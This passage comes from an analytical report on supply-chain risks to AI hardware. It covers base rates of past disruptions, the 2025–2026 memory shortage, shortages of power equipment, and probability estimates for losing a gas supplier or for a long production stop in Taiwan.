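| 1 to 2 weeks | Every 2.0 years |
| 2 to 4 weeks | Every 2.8 years |
| 1 to 2 months | Every 3.7 years |
| 2 months or more | Every 4.9 years |

McKinsey summarises this as a disruption of a month or longer every 3.7 years. If the rows are separate categories, as their labels suggest, the rates for the two longest have to be added, which gives one about every 2.1 years (1 ÷ (1/3.7 + 1/4.9)). Either way, such disruptions are far more frequent than the cases in the table, probably because most of them stop some companies but not the whole industry. The survey relies on memory and judgement during a pandemic, and McKinsey sells advice on supply chains, but it is still useful evidence that long stoppages are common for companies even though industry-wide ones are rare.

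### Whether "critical" ratings help

Governments and researchers also rate which raw materials are critical, usually by combining scores for supply risk and economic importance. These ratings should at least flag the materials whose loss would do harm, though they are not forecasts. Frenzel, Kullik and colleagues (2017), in *Raw material 'criticality'*, reviewed the methods against classical risk theory, found them fundamentally flawed and concluded that many of the materials usually called critical probably are not. *A review of methods and data to determine raw material criticality* (2020) found that researchers poorly understand how the indicators relate to actual outcomes. Hatayama and Tahara started from past disruptions and concluded that earlier ratings had overlooked some of the risks.

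The Geological Survey's new method addresses part of this criticism by estimating probability and damage separately and expressing the result in dollars. The United States used it for the list published in November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Mineral Resources*. For example, China had already restricted tellurium exports, so the economists set the probability of a disruption at 100 percent, but they still recommended taking tellurium off the list because the expected loss was too small.

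Even a good rating of minerals would have missed the worst cases. The Geological Survey dropped helium from its list of critical minerals in 2022, four years before Qatar's plants stopped. The two cases that reached level 3 involved chips and hard drives, which no list of minerals covers because they are manufactured parts.

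## What the base rates imply for AI hardware

An AI data centre consists mostly of manufactured parts, and the inputs in both level 3 cases were manufactured too. The most important parts are accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the memory attached to them. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts the cost of an advanced site at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear power station. A one-gigawatt site therefore costs at least $40 billion, and its builder will pay almost any price for a missing part. That puts AI companies near the front of most queues, but it doesn't help if nobody has the part to sell.

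### What a data centre depends on

The table sorts the main inputs by time to replace.

| Input | Time to replace | Concentration | Stocks | Nearest past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gases and minerals | Weeks to months, if another source has spare output | Qatar made about 30 percent of the world's helium, China about 98 percent of its raw gallium | Weeks for liquid helium, often months for the rest | Neon 2022, quartz 2024, helium 2026 (levels 0 to 2) |
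| Memory, chip packaging, substrates, glass cloth | One to three years | Three companies make almost all advanced memory | About three weeks of memory in late 2025 | Resin 1993 (level 1), hard drives 2011 and car chips 2021 (level 3) |
| Transformers and gas turbines | Two to three years for transformers, about five for turbines | Few foundries can make turbine blades | Very small, because makers build to order | None |
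| Leading-edge chip factories and lithography machines | Three years or more | TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, ASML all of the machines that print their finest layers | Seldom disclosed | None |

Packaging joins an accelerator and its memory into one unit. Most AI chips use TSMC's method, called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The substrate is the small circuit board underneath. Its makers reinforce it with glass cloth so that it doesn't warp in the heat. One Japanese company, Nittobo, weaves most of the finest grade of this cloth.

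The time it takes to replace a lost supply can be a misleading guide to the damage, because running out of a consumable stops production, while a shortage of new equipment mainly limits growth. A chip plant uses helium every day and stops without it. A transformer lasts for decades, so a shortage delays new data centres but leaves existing ones running. Lithography machines also last, so if ASML stopped shipping them, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has, provided it could still get spare parts and repairs. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), a summary of a technology podcast, calls ASML a bottleneck within the bottleneck because it ships only about 50 extreme ultraviolet machines a year, at $350 million each. That limits how fast chip output can grow, and it would matter far more if existing machines were destroyed.

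In January 2022 a fire damaged ASML's factory in Berlin, which makes a part for its lithography machines. Within weeks the company said it expected no significant effect on that year's output.

### How AI caused a memory shortage

The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 is the best live test of how AI hardware copes with a shortage. No supplier failed, and the trigger was a jump in demand, as it was for car chips in 2021, but this time there was a published warning. On 25 September 2024, the consultancy Bain forecast that a rise in demand of about 20 percent would probably be enough to cause a chip shortage, and that AI could easily raise demand by more than that. The forecast, in the technology report accompanying Bain's *Market for AI products and services could reach up to $990 billion* (2024), placed the largest risks in high-bandwidth memory, packaging and substrates.

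High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the accelerator and feeds it data quickly. According to the IEA, the leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If a factory moves 10 percent of its wafers from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, buyers of ordinary memory lose 10 percent of the factory's old output, and AI companies gain only 3.3 percent. The factory's total output in gigabytes falls by 6.7 percent, even though it processes as many wafers as before.

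Inventory hid the problem at first. It fell from almost four months' worth in late 2024 to about three weeks' worth in late 2025. If use had been flat, buyers would have drawn down about 14 weeks of stock in 52 weeks, so output would have covered only 73 percent of use. At that rate, the last three weeks of stock would have lasted another 11 weeks (3 ÷ 0.27), until early 2026. The true gap was probably smaller, because growing use shortens stock cover even when nobody draws on the stock. But the timing fits, since forecasts for phone sales collapsed that winter.

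Prices had risen about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, by the IEA's figures, and they kept rising. In October 2026 a basic laptop memory chip reached $27.50, its nineteenth monthly record in a row and more than twice its price a year earlier (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter, to nearly $200 billion. Shipments rose only about 4 percent. The 369 percent is a rise in revenue, although the headline treats it as a rise in price, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04). Part of that increase reflects a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

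Memory supply hardly responded to price. A 351 percent rise in price brought 4 percent more memory, or about 0.01 percent for each 1 percent rise. DeCarlo, Goodman and Riker had used 0.49 percent for neon. Memory makers were still building new factories.

### Who went without

Buyers of cheap phones and computers lost most. Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, reported that shipments of phone processors would fall by almost a fifth this year. The research firm IDC kept cutting its forecast for phone shipments in 2026:

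| Date of forecast | Expected change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9 percent |
| February 2026 | −12.9 percent |
| May 2026 | −13.9 percent |
| August 2026 | −16.7 percent |

These figures come from *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a report written by the AI model Claude, so they need some caution, though they agree well with the processor figure. Every revision was in the same direction, as AlixPartners' were in 2021. In February, IDC's Nabila Popal said that phones under $100, a segment of 171 million devices, would become "permanently uneconomical". In a market of about 1.25 billion phones, losing that whole segment would explain roughly four-fifths of the expected fall.

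Memory is unlikely to be the only cause, because the oil shock also left households with less to spend, but the pattern of losses points to memory. *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* (Li, 2026) reports a widening gap between premium brands and makers of cheap devices. Memory makes up more of the price of a cheap phone, and people who buy cheap phones are less able to pay extra. At a Hong Kong computer centre, the price of 16 gigabytes of memory rose from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500, and one shop manager said his business had halved, according to *AI keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch* (2026). Some customers bought lower-performing memory or waited.

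AI companies got more hardware than before, though less than they wanted. The IEA says memory was the limiting factor in AI server production from the second half of 2025. Yet the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of the largest AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, and that AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Analysts estimated that memory makers could supply enough for about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year until 2027, roughly what the IEA expected companies to install anyway.

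That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agency had already allowed for shortages in its forecast. Companies might have installed more without the shortage, but nobody can observe how much more. The companies also paid more for what they bought. Han (2026), in *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026*, expected buyers of servers, phones and computers to face higher costs.

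AI companies could not have paid for all of this memory alone. Sales reached nearly $200 billion in one quarter, more than the average of $179 billion a quarter that the leading cloud companies had planned to invest in everything in 2026 ($715 billion ÷ 4). Buyers of all kinds paid about $155 billion more that quarter than a year earlier, for 4 percent more memory.

### Forecasts of packaging and memory

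Packaging was the main constraint before memory. Bain blamed it for much of the GPU shortage of 2023 and 2024, and estimated that makers of CoWoS components would need to almost triple their capacity by 2026 if data-centre demand for GPUs, the most common accelerators, doubled. TSMC's chief executive said in October 2024 that the company would double its capacity in 2025 and add more in 2026, according to *Physical layer*, an anonymous wiki that quotes the earnings call. Doubling capacity and then increasing it by another 50% would triple it, so TSMC's plan was close to what Bain estimated was needed. Packaging still limited the supply of high-end chips in 2025, but by the end of that year the IEA saw memory as the tighter constraint.

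Both problems remained last month. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 listed shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment, along with slow grid connections, as limits on data-centre growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

| Forecast | What it claimed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bain, September 2024 | AI could cause the next chip shortage, with memory, packaging and substrates most at risk | Held for memory and packaging |
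| Bain, September 2024 | Sales of computers up 31 percent and phones up 15 percent from 2023 to 2026, if people took up AI quickly | Untested as a conditional forecast, and phone sales fell instead |
| IDC, November 2025 | Phone shipments down 0.9 percent in 2026 | Failed, on IDC's own later figures |
| TBPN Digest, February 2026 | Chips, not energy, would hold back AI through 2026 | Partly held, since power equipment held it back too |
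| Samsung's finance chief, July 2026 | The shortage deepens in 2027 and lasts through 2028 | Untested |
| Team Group's chief executive | Memory may become unavailable at any price in 2027 | Untested |

Bain's second forecast was that AI phones and computers would compete with data centres for chips. Data centre buyers outbid device makers by so much that the phone market shrank.

The open forecasts come largely from people who sell memory. Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* quotes the head of a memory module maker, whose customers will order early if they believe him. TechRadar's *Analyst talks of 'historic shortage' of RAM as AI boom ramps up* reports that an analyst firm also thinks 2027 could be far worse, which is too vague to score. Intel's forecast of a long chip shortage in 2022 came just before a glut, and double ordering could be hiding a similar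 turn now. The case for a longer shortage is stronger this time, because new factories take two years and, according to Hetzscholdt's report, AI companies have already reserved most of the high-bandwidth memory for 2027 under long-term contracts. A fall in AI investment would probably end the shortage sooner than new factories would.

The memory shortage is provisionally level 2 for AI hardware, because suppliers rationed memory and the AI companies kept building. It is level 3 for phones. Bain's claim about the trigger held, but its claim about net loss is too vague to score. Bain predicted neither a stoppage nor a duration, so the case is not among the fifteen in the count. Adding it as a level 3 would raise the base rate from 18 to 22 percent (4 ÷ 18).

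### Power equipment

Transformers and turbines take longer to replace than memory, but a shortage of them takes effect more slowly. A data centre takes two or three years to build, and a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long, according to *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026). A grid connection can take five to ten years. Turbines are slow to replace because few foundries can make the heat-resistant alloys and single-crystal blades they need. Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* reports that manufacturers have sold their advanced turbines years ahead. Orders rose 70 percent in 2025.

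Some developers have tried to avoid the queue by generating their own power from gas, but they still face the shortage of turbines. The IEA calculates that a reliable private plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the site uses, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need turbines for 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts. Of the 70 gigawatts that developers have proposed, only 5.6 are under construction, according to currentclimatedp's *The IEA Weighs in*.

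Forecasts of delay have become gloomier. In 2025 the IEA thought grid limits might delay up to 20 percent of planned data-centre projects worldwide, according to Data Center Frontier's *New IEA Report Contrasts Energy Bottlenecks with Opportunities for AI*. In June 2026 Eastmoney's *IEA预警电力需求急剧上升 未来数据中心供电模式和技术风向是啥*, a Chinese financial report, relayed an estimate that developers would delay or cancel nearly half of the US projects planned for that year, partly because they could not get transformers, power supplies and batteries. The two figures cover different places and periods, so they do not show that the problem more than doubled.

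They also measure delays against plans that were never realistic. Developers often ask for larger grid connections than they initially need, which resembles double ordering, and the IEA does not expect all the announced projects to go ahead. Local opposition also helped to block or delay 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025.

Actual construction gives a better picture. The IEA's November report counted 93 large AI sites being built, with a combined demand of about 50 gigawatts, about equal to Great Britain's peak demand. It expected 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by 2030, more than three-quarters of it for AI. That is roughly 18 to 23 gigawatts of AI capacity a year, a little below the limit set by memory supply. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) concluded that grids were the real bottleneck. In some places they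 are, but on these figures memory would leave little room for faster growth even if every grid were ready.

The shortage of power equipment resembles no past case in the count. No event triggered it, no source of supply has failed, and it barely affects data centres already in operation. A base rate for stoppages is therefore a poor way to assess it. A more useful measure is how much the shortage slows the growth of AI capacity, which has been rapid so far.

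### Losing one gas supplier

The base rates are more useful for a sudden loss of supply. They can help estimate the chance, in any one year, that a supplier of at least a quarter of the world's output of some chipmaking gas stops for a month or more and that makers of AI chips lose weeks of output as a result.

The trigger has happened about twice since 2006, with neon in 2022 and helium in 2026. Applying Laplace's rule of succession to 2 years out of 21 gives 3 ÷ 23, or 13 percent a year. The US Geological Survey's method gives a similar answer. If chipmakers rely on four gases that each come mainly from one country, and each has the survey's average 4 percent chance of a cutoff, the chance of at least one cutoff is 1 − 0.96^4, or 15 percent.

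Six of the fifteen cases in the count involved materials for making chips: the resin fire, the Japanese earthquake, the Korean chemicals, neon, quartz and helium. None reached level 3 for chipmakers, which gives a corrected estimate of 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5 percent. With only six cases, the true rate could still be as high as 35 percent.

The risk should be lower for AI chips than for chips in general, because a chipmaker short of helium will cut its least profitable products first. TSMC also recycles most of its helium. A reasonable low estimate of the risk is 4 percent. The high estimate, 30 percent, is the rate for inputs that users could not replace within six months.

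| Loss of one gas supplier | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the trigger in a year | 5 percent | 13 percent | 20 percent |
| Chance that it then cuts AI chip output | 4 percent | 12.5 percent | 30 percent |
| Chance of both | 0.2 percent | 1.6 percent | 6 percent |

Either end of the range is unlikely, because both figures would have to be extreme in the same direction. The middle estimate is about once every 60 years. The 2026 helium case could still change that estimate, because Kara's forecast of an accelerator shortage remains open until June 2027.

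### A long stop in Taiwan

The same method works badly for Taiwan. Since its founding in 1987, TSMC has never had a stop of three months or more at its leading-edge plants on the island, whether from a war, a blockade or an earthquake. Earthquakes in 1999 and 2024 interrupted its factories for days or weeks. With no such stop in 39 full years, the correction gives an annual probability of 1 ÷ 41, or 2.4 percent.

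We can learn little about Taiwan from that figure, because the formula would give 2.4 percent for anything that had not happened in 39 years. The main danger is a decision by the Chinese government, which depends on current politics, so a quiet past is weak evidence about it. The low and high figures in the table, 0.5 and 5 percent, are therefore judgements. A reader who thinks China would suffer too much from a war to start one will prefer the low figure.

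Predicting the effect of a shutdown takes less guesswork than predicting whether one will happen. If the plants that make most of the world's advanced chips stop for three months, AI chip output will almost certainly fall.

| Long stop in Taiwan | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the trigger in a year | 0.5 percent | 2.4 percent | 5 percent |
| Chance that it then cuts AI chip output | 80 percent | 95 percent | 100 percent |
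| Chance of both | 0.4 percent | 2.3 percent | 5 percent |

Over five years the middle estimate comes to about 11 percent, and the range runs from 2 to 23 percent.

The two examples have similar probabilities but very different consequences. If the gas shortage cuts AI chip output by 10 percent for three months, or 2.5 percent of a year's production, the expected loss is 0.016 × 2.5, or 0.04 percent of a year's output. If the Taiwan stoppage cuts output by 80 percent for a year, the expected loss is 0.023 × 80, or 1.8 percent, about 45 times as much. Most of the supply risk to AI hardware therefore lies in a case for which the record provides almost no guidance.

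### Why Taiwan lies outside the record

In the past cases, either somebody else could supply the input or the original source came back quickly. Neither would be true in a long stoppage in Taiwan. If buyers held two months of finished chips and the net loss of supply were 80 percent, their stocks would last two and a half months (2 ÷ 0.8). A new factory takes about two years to build and, according to TBPN Digest, another 12 to 18 months of engineering before most of its chips work.

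Replacing all of TSMC's output would take longer still. Bain estimated that raising the world's leading-edge output by 25 to 35 percent would take four or five new factories, costing $40 billion to $75 billion. At that rate, the world's current leading-edge output equals that of about 15 such factories, so replacing 90 percent of it would take 13 or 14, at a cost of roughly $130 billion to $210 billion. AI companies could afford this, since the leading ones planned to spend $715 billion in 2026. But assuming each factory needs 10 to 20 of ASML's machines, the new factories would need 130 to 280 machines, or about three to five and a half years of ASML's entire output. Engineers might rescue some machines from Taiwan, though probably not during a war.

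Forecasters have usually gone wrong by assuming that a disruption would remove the supplier's full share of the market. For AI hardware, the actual loss would be close to that share. The 90 percent figure is for TSMC as a company, which has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, so Taiwan's own share is somewhat lower. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but adapting an accelerator's design to another manufacturer and testing it takes a year or more.

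### What the big loss estimates assume

The best-known estimates of the cost of a conflict over Taiwan run to trillions of dollars. In *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (2024), Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would cost about 10 percent of world GDP and a blockade about half that. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022) estimated that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk.

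The Bloomberg figure covers more than the loss of Taiwanese chips. It also includes trade barriers between China and the West and a shock to financial markets, both of which would do great damage even if every chip plant kept running. The Rhodium figure is closer to an estimate of the loss from the chips alone, since up to $1.6 trillion of it is the yearly revenue of companies that depend on them. But it assumes that these companies can replace almost none of the chips and that their customers do not spend the money on something else. German industrialists made similar assumptions about gas in 2022, and the forecasts of a 12 percent fall in GDP proved wrong.

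The harsher assumption about substitution may be right for chips, however. Carmakers' elasticity of substitution in 2021 was perhaps 0.01, far below the 0.14 that fits Germany's experience with gas. Rhodium's total could also be too low because it leaves out the effects of sanctions and of one industry's losses on the next. Neither study gives a probability of war, so multiplying $10 trillion by a guessed probability would give an expected loss no more reliable than the guess.

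### What would soften the blow

The largest buffer is the hardware that companies already own, because accelerators keep working when no new ones arrive. AI sites tripled in capacity in 18 months, a growth factor of about 2.1 a year (3^(12/18)). At that rate, if deliveries stopped for a year, the world would end up with roughly half the capacity it would otherwise have had, but nearly as much as on the day they stopped, since it would lose only the chips that failed.

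Better software would allow owners to do more work with that capacity. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, and part of that gain needs no new chips. But owners could also lose capacity they already have. The IEA notes that data centres have come under attack in conflict zones.

Factories outside Taiwan will help more as they grow, but wafers alone are not enough. An AI company can't use a chip made in Arizona until it has been packaged with its memory, and much of the world's packaging capacity is also in Taiwan. A government that wanted to protect itself against a halt in Taiwanese production would need both wafer production and packaging elsewhere.

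### Does past resilience carry over?

One view is that AI hardware would cope as other industries have. Forecasters have overestimated most of the losses in the count, and chip sales held up after all nine disasters that Hutcheson examined. AI companies can outbid nearly everyone, as they did for memory. Governments also tend to settle when a shortage starts to hurt both sides. China buys large quantities of chips from Taiwan, so it would have reasons to end a blockade soon.

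The opposing view is that these cases turned out well because of conditions that Taiwan lacks. China could fill the gap in neon, and Washington could grant the concessions that brought the magnets back. In a war over the island, there might be no concession that either side could accept. Money also wouldn't help much with 80 percent of the supply gone. AI companies could buy up the remaining advanced capacity, including the share now used for phones, but they would still have far fewer new chips than they planned.

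For gases, the first view has the stronger evidence. It holds only partly for memory and packaging, because AI companies were protected at the expense of other buyers, and they would lose that protection if the plants failed. Two of the three big memory makers are Korean, so a long production stoppage in South Korea would be more like one in Taiwan than like the present shortage.

If chip supplies from Taiwan stopped for a few weeks, past resilience would still be a fair guide, because chips in transit and in stock would cover much of the gap. Beyond about three months, the second view is more convincing. Its weakness is that, like the warnings about German gas, it relies on reasoning about capacity and construction times, with no past case to check it against. But Germany could buy gas elsewhere, and there are currently very few other sources of advanced chips.
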